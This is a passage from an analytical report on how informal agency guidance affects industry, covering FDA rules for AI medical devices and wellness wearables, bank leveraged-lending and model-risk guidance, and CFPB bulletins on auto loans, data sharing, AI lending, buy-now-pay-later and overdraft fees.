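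| Count | Period | AI devices | With a change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 295 | 30 (10%) |

These figures can't all be right. The two single-year counts add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The device totals also conflict, because subtracting the 2024 and 2025 devices from 794 leaves 331 for 2023, yet Almarie and colleagues call 2024 a record year. The FDA's own records may explain part of the problem. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, and for nine of them the agency's database and the device summary disagreed. On any of the counts, though, more than four-fifths of AI devices had no plan.

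The radiology researchers also found that 22 of the 34 devices they studied received clearance in 2025, just after the final guidance. This timing is consistent with the guidance having encouraged companies to use the plans, but the statute was only two years old, companies had already seen drafts of the guidance, and the count has no comparison group.

The share could be low for reasons other than companies ignoring good advice. Some companies may not intend to change their devices much. Others may not know what they will want to change, and a plan covers only changes that the company can describe when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, a paper on similar plans in European law, identifies this as a serious limit for innovative AI systems. Dabek and colleagues thought that the process was open to both experienced and inexperienced manufacturers,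 and concluded that unidentified barriers remained.

As far as the public record shows, companies that use a plan follow much of the FDA's advice on its contents. According to Eglovitch, 72 percent of the plans reported all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for: a list of changes, a testing protocol, an assessment of the effects and a way to notify users. The radiology researchers found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or specified what drop in performance would trigger retraining.

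### Guidance that loosens requirements

Some FDA guidance describes what companies can do without the agency's permission. Part of it explains the limits Congress set on the agency's authority. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient, if the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations. The FDA has no power over software within these exclusions. Other products are legally devices but come under the FDA's enforcement discretion, which protects a company less than a statutory exclusion does.

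On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both decision support and wellness products. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), it will now ease enforcement for certain software that gives a health professional a single diagnosis or treatment instead of several options. The wellness guidance, which replaced a 2019 version, now includes some products that use light or other non-invasive sensing to estimate measurements such as blood pressure. According to the newsletter Synaptic Digest's *FDA Changed the Rules for Wellness Apps. Are You Still a Device?*, this change reversed the position behind a 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands. Makers still can't claim that these products diagnose or manage a disease. The products can send alerts to users, but an alert can't name a disease or call a reading abnormal.

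Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a more deregulatory approach and notes that the FDA also withdrew a document on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the FDA kept most of its existing policies on decision support. Both accounts can be true, since a revision that is modest overall may still determine whether a company can sell a particular wristband.

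Researchers can't easily tell what companies have done with this freedom, because a product under enforcement discretion may need no submission and so leaves no summary to count. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides the closest measurement. It compares some established types of device for which the FDA formally loosened the rules with types whose rules stayed the same. After deregulation, more companies entered the market, new technologies increased in number and quality, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Small firms and those with little regulatory experience gained the most. But these were formal rule changes, and companies may invest less in response to guidance, which the next FDA commissioner can withdraw.

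Much of the risk passes to users. If a blood pressure wristband qualifies under the wellness policy, the FDA has not checked its accuracy before sale. A reading that is too low may lead someone with high blood pressure to put off seeing a doctor. The ban on medical claims limits the company's advertising but has less influence on how wearers interpret their readings.

Companies also take on some risk. Rogers points out that FDA clearance gives a manufacturer some legal protection. A company without clearance is more exposed to lawsuits, which can cost up to 3.8 percent of annual revenue, and that exposure may encourage it to spend more on safety.

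Patients have few ways to object to this kind of guidance. A federal appeals court has allowed people protected by a regulation to challenge guidance that loosens it and leaves too little room for exceptions. The agency must then make a regulation or stay open to stricter treatment in individual cases. Parrillo doubts that staying open to stricter treatment helps much, because patients and their advocates are seldom present when an agency decides whether to act against a particular company. He recommends that agencies ask for their views when writing the guidance. The FDA did not do so for the January revisions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes that were more than minor.

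### Wu and Cortez on informal regulation

Legal scholars disagree about whether an agency should rely on informal methods at all when technology is changing quickly. In *Agency Threats*, the law professor Tim Wu (2011) defended agencies that, instead of making a rule, warn an industry about what they might do. He argued that when a technology or business model is new, the facts are unclear and still changing, so a binding rule could easily be wrong, while a warning can influence companies as the agency learns. He thought informal methods were much harder to justify in a mature industry.

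Jerry Brito (2014), in a critical reply, called such threats "completely unenforceable" and wrote that agencies often use informal documents to avoid White House review and other checks. Raso found that agencies seldom use significant guidance to avoid rulemaking, which is some evidence against Brito's account as a general explanation. The finding does not address the complaint that companies may have no decision to challenge in court.

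In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, used the FDA's history to argue against Wu's position. In 1987, as computers were spreading through medicine, the FDA published a draft policy on which software it would regulate. It revised the draft in 1989, never finalised it, and withdrew it in 2005. Cortez argued that a cautious start tends to become permanent. Companies build their products around the informal policy, the agency gets used to it, and a firmer approach becomes harder to introduce each year. He accepted that an agency might begin with guidance, but wanted it to set a time limit and then move to binding rules or enforcement.

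Wu and Cortez disagree less than they appear to, since Wu's defence also no longer applies once an industry has settled down. The main question is whether an agency will recognise when this has happened and act on it. Cortez's example is good evidence that an agency may not, although one agency's failure cannot show how often this happens.

The cybersecurity guidance gives each of them some support. The FDA could revise its advice as threats changed, and reviewers were getting the documents they wanted years before the law required them. But the agency relied on guidance for eight years, and the core recommendations became binding only because Congress intervened. Informal methods worked reasonably well here because companies needed clearance. The 1980s draft had no such force over software whose makers believed they could sell it without clearance.

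Generative AI comes closer to the conditions Wu had in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it, and had discussed the subject at two advisory committee meetings. Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after they are sold.

Cortez's worry seems more apt for wearables, where the FDA has relied on enforcement discretion for years. Within a year, the agency went from sending WHOOP a warning letter to publishing a policy that would allow similar products. A competitor that had dropped its own blood pressure feature after reading the letter would have been at a disadvantage to any company that kept one.

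## Guidance backed by bank examiners

The FDA has the most leverage over a company before its device goes on sale. A bank needs no permission for most of its loans, but examiners check them later. Three federal agencies do most of this work: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

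### From a criticism to a lower rating

Examiners read a bank's procedures and then test them against real transactions. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing March 2013 Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2014) describes how they do this for loans to heavily indebted companies. They review the bank's lending policies, limits and internal reports, and then examine individual loans. Large loans shared by several banks are reviewed in a joint examination called the Shared National Credit programme. Examiners sometimes compare the same line of business across several banks.

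Examiners rate the loans they review. A "pass" loan raises no particular concern. "Special mention" marks a potential weakness, and "substandard", "doubtful" and "loss" mark increasingly serious doubts about repayment. One weak loan rarely matters much, but if a bank keeps making loans rated below pass, examiners will question its management. Examiners usually start with a confidential written criticism, often called a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must resolve. If it doesn't, or if the criticisms accumulate, examiners can lower the bank's rating. Under the CAMELS system, they score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give an overall score. The management score is the one most likely to worsen if a bank disregards guidance on managing risk.

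A poor rating can lead to higher deposit insurance premiums, more frequent examinations and trouble getting approval for a merger or a new branch. A holding company that loses its "well managed" status also faces limits on expanding into other financial businesses. Part of the pressure from examiners therefore comes indirectly from pre-approval requirements, because a bank that annoys them over a loan today may need their agency's consent to buy a competitor next year.

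Large banks do lose their "well managed" status. Campbell (2026) reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that the Federal Reserve considered roughly 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, up sharply from 2024. The Fed had revised its rating system, so the increase is poor evidence that the banks' management had improved.

Examiners' ratings and criticisms of banks are confidential, so researchers outside the agencies can't see which bank got into trouble over which guidance document. To measure the effect of guidance, they need to study conduct that is recorded in data they can access.

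### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

Corporate loans leave such a record, so the best-measured case of guidance changing conduct comes from finance rather than technology. Banks and nonbank lenders, such as investment funds, finance the same kinds of company, often through the same loan, but examiners supervise only the banks. Researchers can therefore compare affected and unaffected lenders loan by loan, which the FDA's device summaries do not allow.

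A leveraged loan is a loan to a company whose debt is high relative to its earnings, often to pay for a buyout. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC proposed guidance on such loans in March 2012, received 16 comment letters, and published the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013) a year later. They wrote that it was "not being adopted as a rule" but gave it a "compliance date" of 21 May 2013.

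The agencies let each bank write its own definition of a leveraged loan, but they described common characteristics. One was total debt of more than four times a company's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), or senior debt, which has first claim on repayment, of more than three times. They also said that total debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". Supervisors commonly looked for evidence that a company could pay off all its senior secured debt, or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years. Some commenters feared that examiners would treat these numbers as fixed limits, but the agencies replied that the numbers were only guides.

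In a hypothetical example, a private equity firm wants to buy a company with EBITDA of $50 million, using $325 million of debt, or 6.5 times EBITDA. To repay half the debt in seven years, the company would need about $23 million a year after interest, taxes and investment. If it expects to have only $15 million a year, it would repay about a third of the debt in that time. A bank could still make the loan, but it would need other evidence that the company can repay, such as strong support from the buyer. Without it, the bank risks having the loan rated special mention or worse on the day it lends.

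The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC published their FAQ on 7 November 2014, more than 19 months after the guidance. Much of it was conciliatory. The agencies repeated that six times EBITDA was not a strict limit and that a loan with few protections for the lender would not automatically fail. But they disclosed that they "have criticized institutions that originate non-pass leveraged loans". They expected a bank's policies to deter such loans even when the bank planned to sell the whole loan to other investors, and they warned that they would scrutinise attempts to get around their expectations.

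### What lenders did

Banks made more leveraged loans, not fewer, after the 2013 guidance. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies had clarified it in the FAQ. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks.

A general fall in demand would not explain this move, because nonbanks would have lost business too. A shift in demand towards the kinds of loan nonbanks specialise in could still explain it.

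*Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States* (Calem, Correa and Lee, 2017) studied the same episode with confidential records from the Shared National Credit programme. The records came from 18 banks that account for about 90 percent of the market in shared loans, and covered the end of 2009 to the third quarter of 2015. Because the records don't identify leveraged loans, the researchers instead used loans to borrowers rated below investment grade (BB or lower). They calculated the share of each lender's new term loans (loans that a company borrows in full and repays over a set period) that went to these borrowers.

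They found no decline after the 2013 guidance, and the share at banks rose in the first quarter. After the FAQ it fell by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on whether they looked at one, two, three or four quarters. Among the 125 most active lenders, the share at banks fell by 15 to 37 points. Nonbanks showed no clear change. They controlled for market volatility, interest rates and investors' appetite for junk bonds, the other main way for risky companies to borrow.

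However, nonbanks are a weak comparison group in this study. More than 90 percent of their lending in these records already went to borrowers below investment grade, so that percentage could not rise much even if demand changed. The records also leave out loans that nonbanks arranged themselves, so they can't show the full migration that Kim and colleagues found.

The Federal Reserve's 2015 stress test is unlikely to have caused the fall. The Fed introduced the test at about the same time as the FAQ, and used it to ask large banks how they would cope with a sharp deterioration in corporate debt. But Calem and colleagues found cutbacks both among banks that took the test and among banks that did not.

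The result also seems to conflict with the finding that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks. The studies may disagree partly because they grouped banks differently, since the stress-tested banks are not exactly the same banks as the most closely supervised ones. The evidence that banks responded after the FAQ is therefore stronger than the evidence about which banks responded.

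### Why the FAQ had an effect when the guidance did not

Neither document was legally binding, and the FAQ mostly explained numbers that the agencies had published in 2013. The FAQ may have worked because it was clearer, because banks had learned by then that examiners were criticising loans, or both. Calem and colleagues thought that such a detailed document, more than a year after the guidance, suggested that regulators had been following up with banks and had found weaknesses. They said the FAQ might have marked the end of a long exchange between regulators and banks. If so, examiners caused some of the effect, and that part would have appeared without the FAQ.

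A slow response to the 2013 guidance is a less convincing explanation. Banks needed time to rewrite their policies, but with a slow response, their risky lending should have levelled off or declined gradually before November 2014. In the earlier formula, the cost of following the guidance hardly changed that month. Banks probably changed their estimates of how likely they were to face criticism and how much it would cost them.

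In 2006 the agencies also warned banks against concentrating too much of their lending in commercial real estate. According to a study by Bassett and Marsh that Calem and colleagues cite, the guidance significantly affected the growth of such lending at the banks most exposed to it.

### Where the risk went

The agencies wanted banks to be more careful and the financial system to be safer, but it is doubtful that the system became safer. Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending. A bank that declined to finance the buyout in the example might then have lent to the fund that did. The bank would be better protected, since the fund's investors would take the first losses, but it would still be exposed to the same borrower. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks lent on laxer terms than banks.

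Calem and colleagues also found that the guidance had no effect on loans rated CCC or below, the riskiest category, which is a shortcoming if the aim was to stop the most dangerous loans. Most of the decline was in loans rated BB or B. One explanation is that banks made few CCC loans to begin with, which would leave little to cut.

*Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report, which found that bank loans to private credit funds, nonbanks that lend directly to companies, have grown over the past decade. The guidance can explain only part of such a long trend. The report was also limited by a lack of information about the market, which is a drawback of lending moving to firms that examiners do not visit.

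### The withdrawal

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, later concluded that the 2013 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them, and the agencies had never submitted the guidance. The act's definition of a rule covers more than legislative rules, so the GAO's finding did not make the guidance binding. It did give critics a strong procedural argument against it.

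On 5 December 2025 the OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew both the guidance and the FAQ, citing the GAO's finding and calling the documents "overly restrictive". They said the documents had caused a significant drop in banks' market share and pushed this lending to firms outside the agencies' supervision. Their account agrees with the direction of the studies' findings, but the agencies were defending a decision and offered no new measurements.

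The agencies replaced the guidance with eight general principles. Banks should still define a leveraged loan, analyse whether the borrower can repay and monitor the loan until it ends. The principles contain no multiples of earnings, and instead of testing whether a borrower can repay half its debt in five to seven years, they ask banks to consider whether it can reduce debt "over a reasonable period". Examiners will continue to review individual loans. The agencies also promised to use notice and comment for any further guidance on the subject.

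The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) noted that the Fed's version remained in place for the institutions it regulates, and that it was an open question whether that version had any legal effect. Researchers could use the split to compare lending by banks under the OCC and FDIC with lending by banks under the Fed. But the Fed also supervises the parent companies of many OCC-supervised banks, so the largest lenders don't fit cleanly into either group.

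There is little to show that banks returned to the market in 2026. In *What the Rescission of the 2013 Leveraged Lending Guidance Means*, Ocejo (2026) discussed the withdrawal in February with staff of the LSTA, a loan-market trade association, and called it "potentially significant", which is an expectation about what banks might do. Any increase in lending would be hard to attribute to the withdrawal alone, because supervision is changing in other ways too. In *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, Berry (2026) reported in October that the Fed was reorganising its supervision into five regions and planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. If the most closely supervised banks are the ones that follow guidance, fewer banks may follow it in future.

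### Guidance on banks' models and AI

The most important technology guidance for banks concerns the models they use to make decisions. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. It is widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

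Suppose that a bank builds a machine-learning model to predict which small businesses will default on their loans. Under SR 26-2, good practice would include these steps:

- The developers write down what the model is for and test it on data they did not use to build it, including data from a different period.
- Experts with enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to force changes, examine its design, data and assumptions. The agencies call this "effective challenge".
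- The bank generally validates the model before using it. If it can't wait, it limits the model's use or watches it more closely.
- Once the model is in use, staff compare its predictions with actual defaults and adjust or rebuild it if it no longer performs well.

The same principles apply if the bank buys the model from a vendor that will not reveal its code. The bank should still learn how the vendor designed the model and check its results. It should do more work on models whose errors could cause more harm, so a model that prices a whole loan portfolio deserves more testing than one that affects a few accounts.

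SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank in the example uses a chatbot to summarise loan applications, it must decide for itself which controls are appropriate. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

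The agencies also changed what they say about enforcement. In the 2014 FAQ, they told banks that examiners were criticising weak loans. In SR 26-2, they promise that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that skips validation should therefore not be criticised for departing from the guidance, but the agencies could still act if examiners decide that the omission was unsafe. The promise will matter less if examiners often decide this.

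The evidence that banks follow the guidance is much weaker than the evidence for leveraged lending. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the earlier version. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe keeping an inventory of models as "common industry practice". In 2025 the OCC explained that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had thought it did. None of this measures how many models banks test, or whether the testing catches errors. Banks also have a reason to check their models even without the guidance, because a faulty model could lose them money.

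Outsiders can see loans but not validation reports. Agency researchers could use examination records, much as Calem and colleagues used loan records, to count how many models banks validated before first use. They could then check whether the number fell after April 2026, now that banks no longer expect criticism for departing from the guidance.

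## CFPB guidance to banks and to financial technology firms

The 2013 leveraged lending guidance applied only to banks, so researchers had to compare them with lenders the agencies had never addressed. The CFPB writes guidance for both banks and nonbanks. According to Parrillo, it oversees about 150 banks and similar institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, and well over 15,000 other companies, including payday lenders, debt collectors and mortgage servicers. It can examine all of the banks, but many of the nonbanks face only the risk of an enforcement case.

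### Banks and nonbanks under one agency

A person who had held senior posts at the CFPB told Parrillo that banks read guidance and usually act on it, while nonbanks are "more resistant to changing their business practices". Banks are in regular contact with the agencies that supervise them. Many nonbanks would rather avoid the CFPB's notice, and a small firm can realistically hope to do so, because states license most nonbanks and the CFPB often has little information about those with small market shares. Nonbanks also need no federal consent to merge or open a branch. Most banks employ a full-time compliance officer, but a nonbank may decide that it can't afford one.

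Other regulators add to the pressure on banks. A former CFPB official who now advises financial companies said that when one bank disagreed with the CFPB's demands, the OCC refused to let it grow until it settled. She also recalled an examiner who criticised a bank by citing his own article in the Federal Reserve's magazine. She thought this improper, but the bank did not want to fight its examiner.

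The same official said that firms subject to examination worry more about examinations than about enforcement, because they know an examination is coming. At a nonbank that faces only enforcement, the response to guidance depends on its compliance culture, or on whether it has private equity investors who insist on following guidance.

Large mortgage servicers, which collect payments and deal with borrowers who fall behind, behave more like banks. A few firms do most of the business, and the CFPB has treated the industry as a high priority since the agency was founded. It chooses which nonbanks to examine partly by the size of the market and the firm's share of it, so a large servicer can expect an examination. This suggests that the prospect of an examination matters more than whether a firm has a bank charter. But large servicers can also afford compliance staff, which may explain some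 of the difference. The evidence for the contrast also comes from a few former officials, none of whom measured what companies did.

### The 2013 bulletin on car loans

There is measured evidence for car loans. When a buyer borrows through a dealer, the dealer usually sends the application to several lenders. An interested lender quotes a minimum interest rate, and the dealer can charge the buyer a higher rate and keep part of the difference. For example, if the lender quotes 5 percent on a five-year, $20,000 loan and the dealer charges 7 percent, the buyer pays about $1,100 extra and never sees the lower rate. If dealers add more for Black and Hispanic buyers, race affects the price even when the lender ignored it.

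On 21 March 2013 the agency published a bulletin, the CFPB's *Indirect Auto Lending and Compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2013). It explained that lenders in these arrangements were probably "creditors" under the act, which bans discrimination in lending. A lender could therefore be liable if its markup policy produced racial disparities, including disparities that appeared only when someone compared different dealers. The CFPB suggested two main ways to reduce the risk:

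- Keep markups but control them. The lender would explain the law to dealers, analyse prices at each dealer and across all its loans, restrict or drop dealers with unexplained disparities, and repay affected customers.
- End the dealer's discretion over the rate and pay the dealer another way, such as a flat fee for each loan.

The bulletin applied to both banks and nonbanks. Some of it was not new to banks, since the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *CFPB Bulletin on Indirect Auto Lending* (2013) described it as consistent with the Federal Reserve's existing position.

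Hoffman reports in *BB&T Bank Ends Flat-Rate Dealer Compensation Program* that only two lenders, BMO Harris and BB&T, switched to flat fees. BMO Harris switched in April 2014 and reportedly told dealers it was responding to the bulletin, according to American Banker's *CFPB Lauds BMO Harris for Switch to Flat-Fee Pricing on Auto Loans*. BB&T followed in July 2015. Auto Finance News reported that Ally, one of the largest car lenders, and its major competitors kept markups but monitored them much more strictly. Toyota's lending arm limited markups under an enforcement agreement, according to American Banker's *How CFPB's Auto Enforcement Actions Are Disrupting the Industry*.

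Car lending shrank at both banks that switched to flat fees. Banking Exchange's *Bureau drives some to exit lane* reports that BMO Harris's car-loan portfolio had been growing faster than the national total, but after the switch it shrank by 4.7 percent while the national total grew by 8.3 percent. The bank denied that flat fees had caused an earlier drop in its monthly deals, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. BB&T's balance fell from $15.1 billion at the end of 2015 to $13.4 billion two years later, and the bank partly blamed its new pricing. A dealer that can choose between lenders has a reason to avoid the one that pays less, so a bank that followed the more demanding suggestion stood to lose business unless its competitors did the same.

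### The effect on interest rates

Counting flat-fee lenders would miss the effect of closer monitoring at other lenders. In *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, Butler, Mayer and Weston (2021) measured what borrowers paid. Car lenders do not record race but mortgage lenders do, so the researchers matched the mortgages in a 1 percent sample of US credit records to a federal mortgage database. They used six characteristics, including the year, neighbourhood and amount, and kept only unique matches. This gave them the race, income and credit history of about 79,000 people a year.

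To test interest rates, the researchers used 25,697 car loans from 2011 to 2017, of which 4,874 went to Black or Hispanic borrowers. They estimated how much more these borrowers paid than white borrowers after controlling for credit score, income, loan size and other differences. The gap fell from 0.84 percentage points in 2011–2013 to 0.35 in 2014–2017, a drop of 58 percent. Because the gap is measured against white borrowers, a general fall in interest rates would not produce this result.

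A gradual decline in discrimination is a less likely explanation, because the gap showed no clear trend before 2013. The gap also narrowed mainly in the counties where nonbanks, which usually lend through dealers, had the largest share of car loans. Elsewhere the change was not statistically significant. The counties with the most nonbank lending tend to be urban, however, so some other change in cities could have contributed. Lenders don't seem to have responded by turning minority applicants away, since the racial gap in approvals did not widen.

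The study covers only people who took out a mortgage alone between 2010 and 2016, and they have better credit than most. The researchers could not see the markups or identify the lender. A 2022 revision, *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, changed the description of the result from a fall in discrimination to a 60 percent cut in "unexplained racial differences in interest rates".

Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the bulletin. In December 2013, nine months after the bulletin came out, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $98 million over discriminatory markups, and more cases followed. Butler and colleagues treat all of 2013 as part of the "before" period, and their yearly estimates show the large drop between 2013 and 2014. Lenders may have ignored the bulletin until they saw the Ally order, or they may have started work in March and needed months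 to change their agreements with dealers. Every lender in the market knew about both the bulletin and the order, so there is no comparison group that knew only about the bulletin.

The result also qualifies the contrast between banks and nonbanks. Before the CFPB gained the power to examine large nonbank car lenders in 2015, the gap had already narrowed in the counties where nonbanks were strongest. Most nonbank car loans come from the finance arms of car manufacturers, which could hardly expect to escape the agency's notice. A $98 million order against a competitor may have been enough to change their lending.

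### The repeal in 2018

In December 2017 the GAO concluded that the bulletin was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as it had for the leveraged lending guidance. Congress then passed a resolution that the bulletin "shall have no force or effect" (Congressional Record, 2018). President Trump signed the resolution on 21 May 2018, but it did not change the law against lending discrimination.

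BB&T had gone back to markups two months earlier. F&I and Showroom's *BB&T Switches Back to Markups as CFPB Shifts Away From Enforcement* (2018) reports that the bank announced the move about a week after Mick Mulvaney, the CFPB's acting director, took enforcement powers away from the agency's fair lending office. BB&T's chief executive had told investors in January that the CFPB "came in with an iron club" and that the bank expected to return to its old pricing soon. The bulletin was still in place, although the GAO's finding had put it in doubt. Lost business and a weaker threat of enforcement therefore explain the timing better than the repeal does. Butler and colleagues' data end in 2017, so they can't show whether the racial gap widened again.

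### Bank data and apps

Many budgeting and payment apps obtained a customer's data by logging in to the bank with the customer's password, a method called screen scraping. A safer method is an application programming interface (API), through which the bank sends the data directly to the app. The CFPB's 2017 principles on sharing bank data had almost no pressure behind them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB releases consumer protection principles for consumer-authorized sharing of financial information* (2017), the agency said that the principles were not binding and did not signal its enforcement priorities.

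Banks moved towards APIs. When the CFPB (2023) proposed a binding rule in October 2023, it estimated that about half of all access by outside companies went through APIs, whereas most had used screen scraping as recently as 2021. The largest banks accounted for much of the change. At the end of 2022, only 5 to 10 percent of all institutions holding customer data offered an API that worked without the customer's password.

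The American Bankers Association (2024), which lobbies for banks, describes this as progress made since the principles. But large banks had good reasons to build APIs even if the CFPB had published nothing. Several had disrupted screen scraping in 2015, and JPMorgan Chase signed a data-sharing agreement with Finicity, a company that connects apps to banks, three months before the principles came out. The biggest shift came at least four years after the principles. The CFPB itself pointed to banks' wish for safer technology and their customers' demand for apps, and thought that awareness of a 2010 law on data access may have helped. The cost was also low for large banks, with a median of $3.37 per account a year for those that ran their own system.

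### AI lending and "buy now, pay later"

A no-action letter is a form of enforcement discretion in which an agency tells one company that it does not intend to act against a particular product. The CFPB gave one in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender whose model uses machine learning and considers applicants' education. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reports that several Democratic senators objected, arguing that education data could lead to discrimination and that such letters should not give immunity from the lending discrimination law.

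In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart's own testing. The model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. Upstart had built the model before it received the letter, so these results are not evidence that the letter changed anything. In 2022 Upstart asked the CFPB to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without waiting for the agency's review. By then it seems to have valued that freedom more than the letter's protection.

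The CFPB's circulars of 2022 and 2023 dealt with lenders that use algorithms to reject applicants. The law already required lenders to give specific reasons for a rejection, and the CFPB explained that using a complicated model did not excuse them from doing so. Lenders also could not tick the closest reason on the agency's sample form if the real one was different. If a model marked someone down for where they shopped, the lender would have to say so in enough detail for the applicant to understand.

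Outsiders can't easily tell whether rejection letters improved, because lenders don't publish them, but examiners can compare the letters with the model. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had directed some lenders to test how they selected the reasons they gave, which suggests that the circulars had not resolved the problem even at examined firms. Where letters did improve, the lender may have been responding to the binding law or to an examiner rather than to the circulars.

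In May 2024 the CFPB issued an interpretive rule on "buy now, pay later" loans, which split a purchase into a few payments, usually without interest. The CFPB concluded that many of these lenders had to follow some credit card rules, including investigating disputes, crediting refunds and sending statements. Klarna, one of the largest lenders, replied that it already met the standards on disputes, refunds and billing information. If that is accurate, the rule changed little at Klarna. A trade association sued in October 2024, and by March 2025 the CFPB had told the court that it planned to revoke the rule, so lenders that had put off expensive changes lost nothing by waiting.

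### Overdraft and bounced-payment fees

Banks charge an overdraft fee when they cover a payment that exceeds the customer's balance, and many also charged a fee when they refused the payment. CFPB figures for banks with more than $1 billion in assets show that revenue from both fees fell from about $12 billion in 2019 to $5.8 billion in 2023. No new rule required banks to cut these fees. The CFPB did not complete a rule for large banks until December 2024, and Congress overturned it in May 2025 before it took effect.

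The agency had put pressure on banks in other ways. In December 2021 it criticised their reliance on the fees and promised to more closely supervise the banks that depended on them most. In 2022 it ordered Regions Bank to pay $191 million over surprise overdraft fees, and a month later it published guidance that such fees were probably unlawful.

Competition is the main rival explanation for the fall in overdraft revenue. Ally dropped its overdraft fees in June 2021, six months before the CFPB's announcement, and online services such as Chime were attracting customers with accounts that had none. Capital One announced the end of its fees on the same day as the CFPB's criticism, so it must have decided earlier, though it may have known what the agency was planning. Pandemic relief payments also reduced overdrafts by leaving customers with more money in their accounts. But revenue kept falling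 in 2022 and 2023, after the payments had stopped, so they can't explain the whole decline.

Researchers could compare banks with just over $10 billion in assets to banks with just under that amount, which the CFPB does not normally examine. Competition should affect both groups in similar ways, so if fees fell much more at the larger banks, supervision would be the more likely cause.

### After the withdrawal of May 2025

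On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its "buy now, pay later" rule. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) lists eight policy statements, seven interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 others, such as circulars and bulletins. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal might not be final. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, points out that the CFPB did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions. It withdrew them mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance.

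The withdrawal is a flawed test of the guidance for the same reason as the car-loan case. The CFPB was also dropping lawsuits, and in an internal memo in April 2025 it told staff to halve the number of examinations and shift them back towards banks. A nonbank that abandoned a practice that year may have done so because it no longer expected an examination or a lawsuit.

APIs remained in use after the policy changed. JPMorgan Chase kept the technology, which served its own interests, and began to charge for it. In September 2025 the bank agreed with Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, on what Plaid would pay for access to customers' data. Flat fees on car loans, which lost lenders business, had already ended at BB&T in 2018.

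Little evidence on the other practices had been published by late 2026, and some of it will be hard to interpret. The lending discrimination law still requires lenders to explain why they reject applicants. New York passed its own licensing law for "buy now, pay later" lenders in May 2025, so a company that keeps sending statements may be preparing for state regulators. Overdraft fees are easier to follow because banks report the revenue. If large banks bring the fees back while competition stays as strong, fear of the CFPB probably explains more of the earlier decline than the banks' announcements suggested.

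## FTC guidance on advertising, privacy and AI claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has much less leverage over most companies than the CFPB has over a bank. It does not approve products or advertisements in advance, and its consumer protection staff do not regularly examine companies. They enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", through individual cases, and must prove a violation in each one even if the company ignored an FTC guide.

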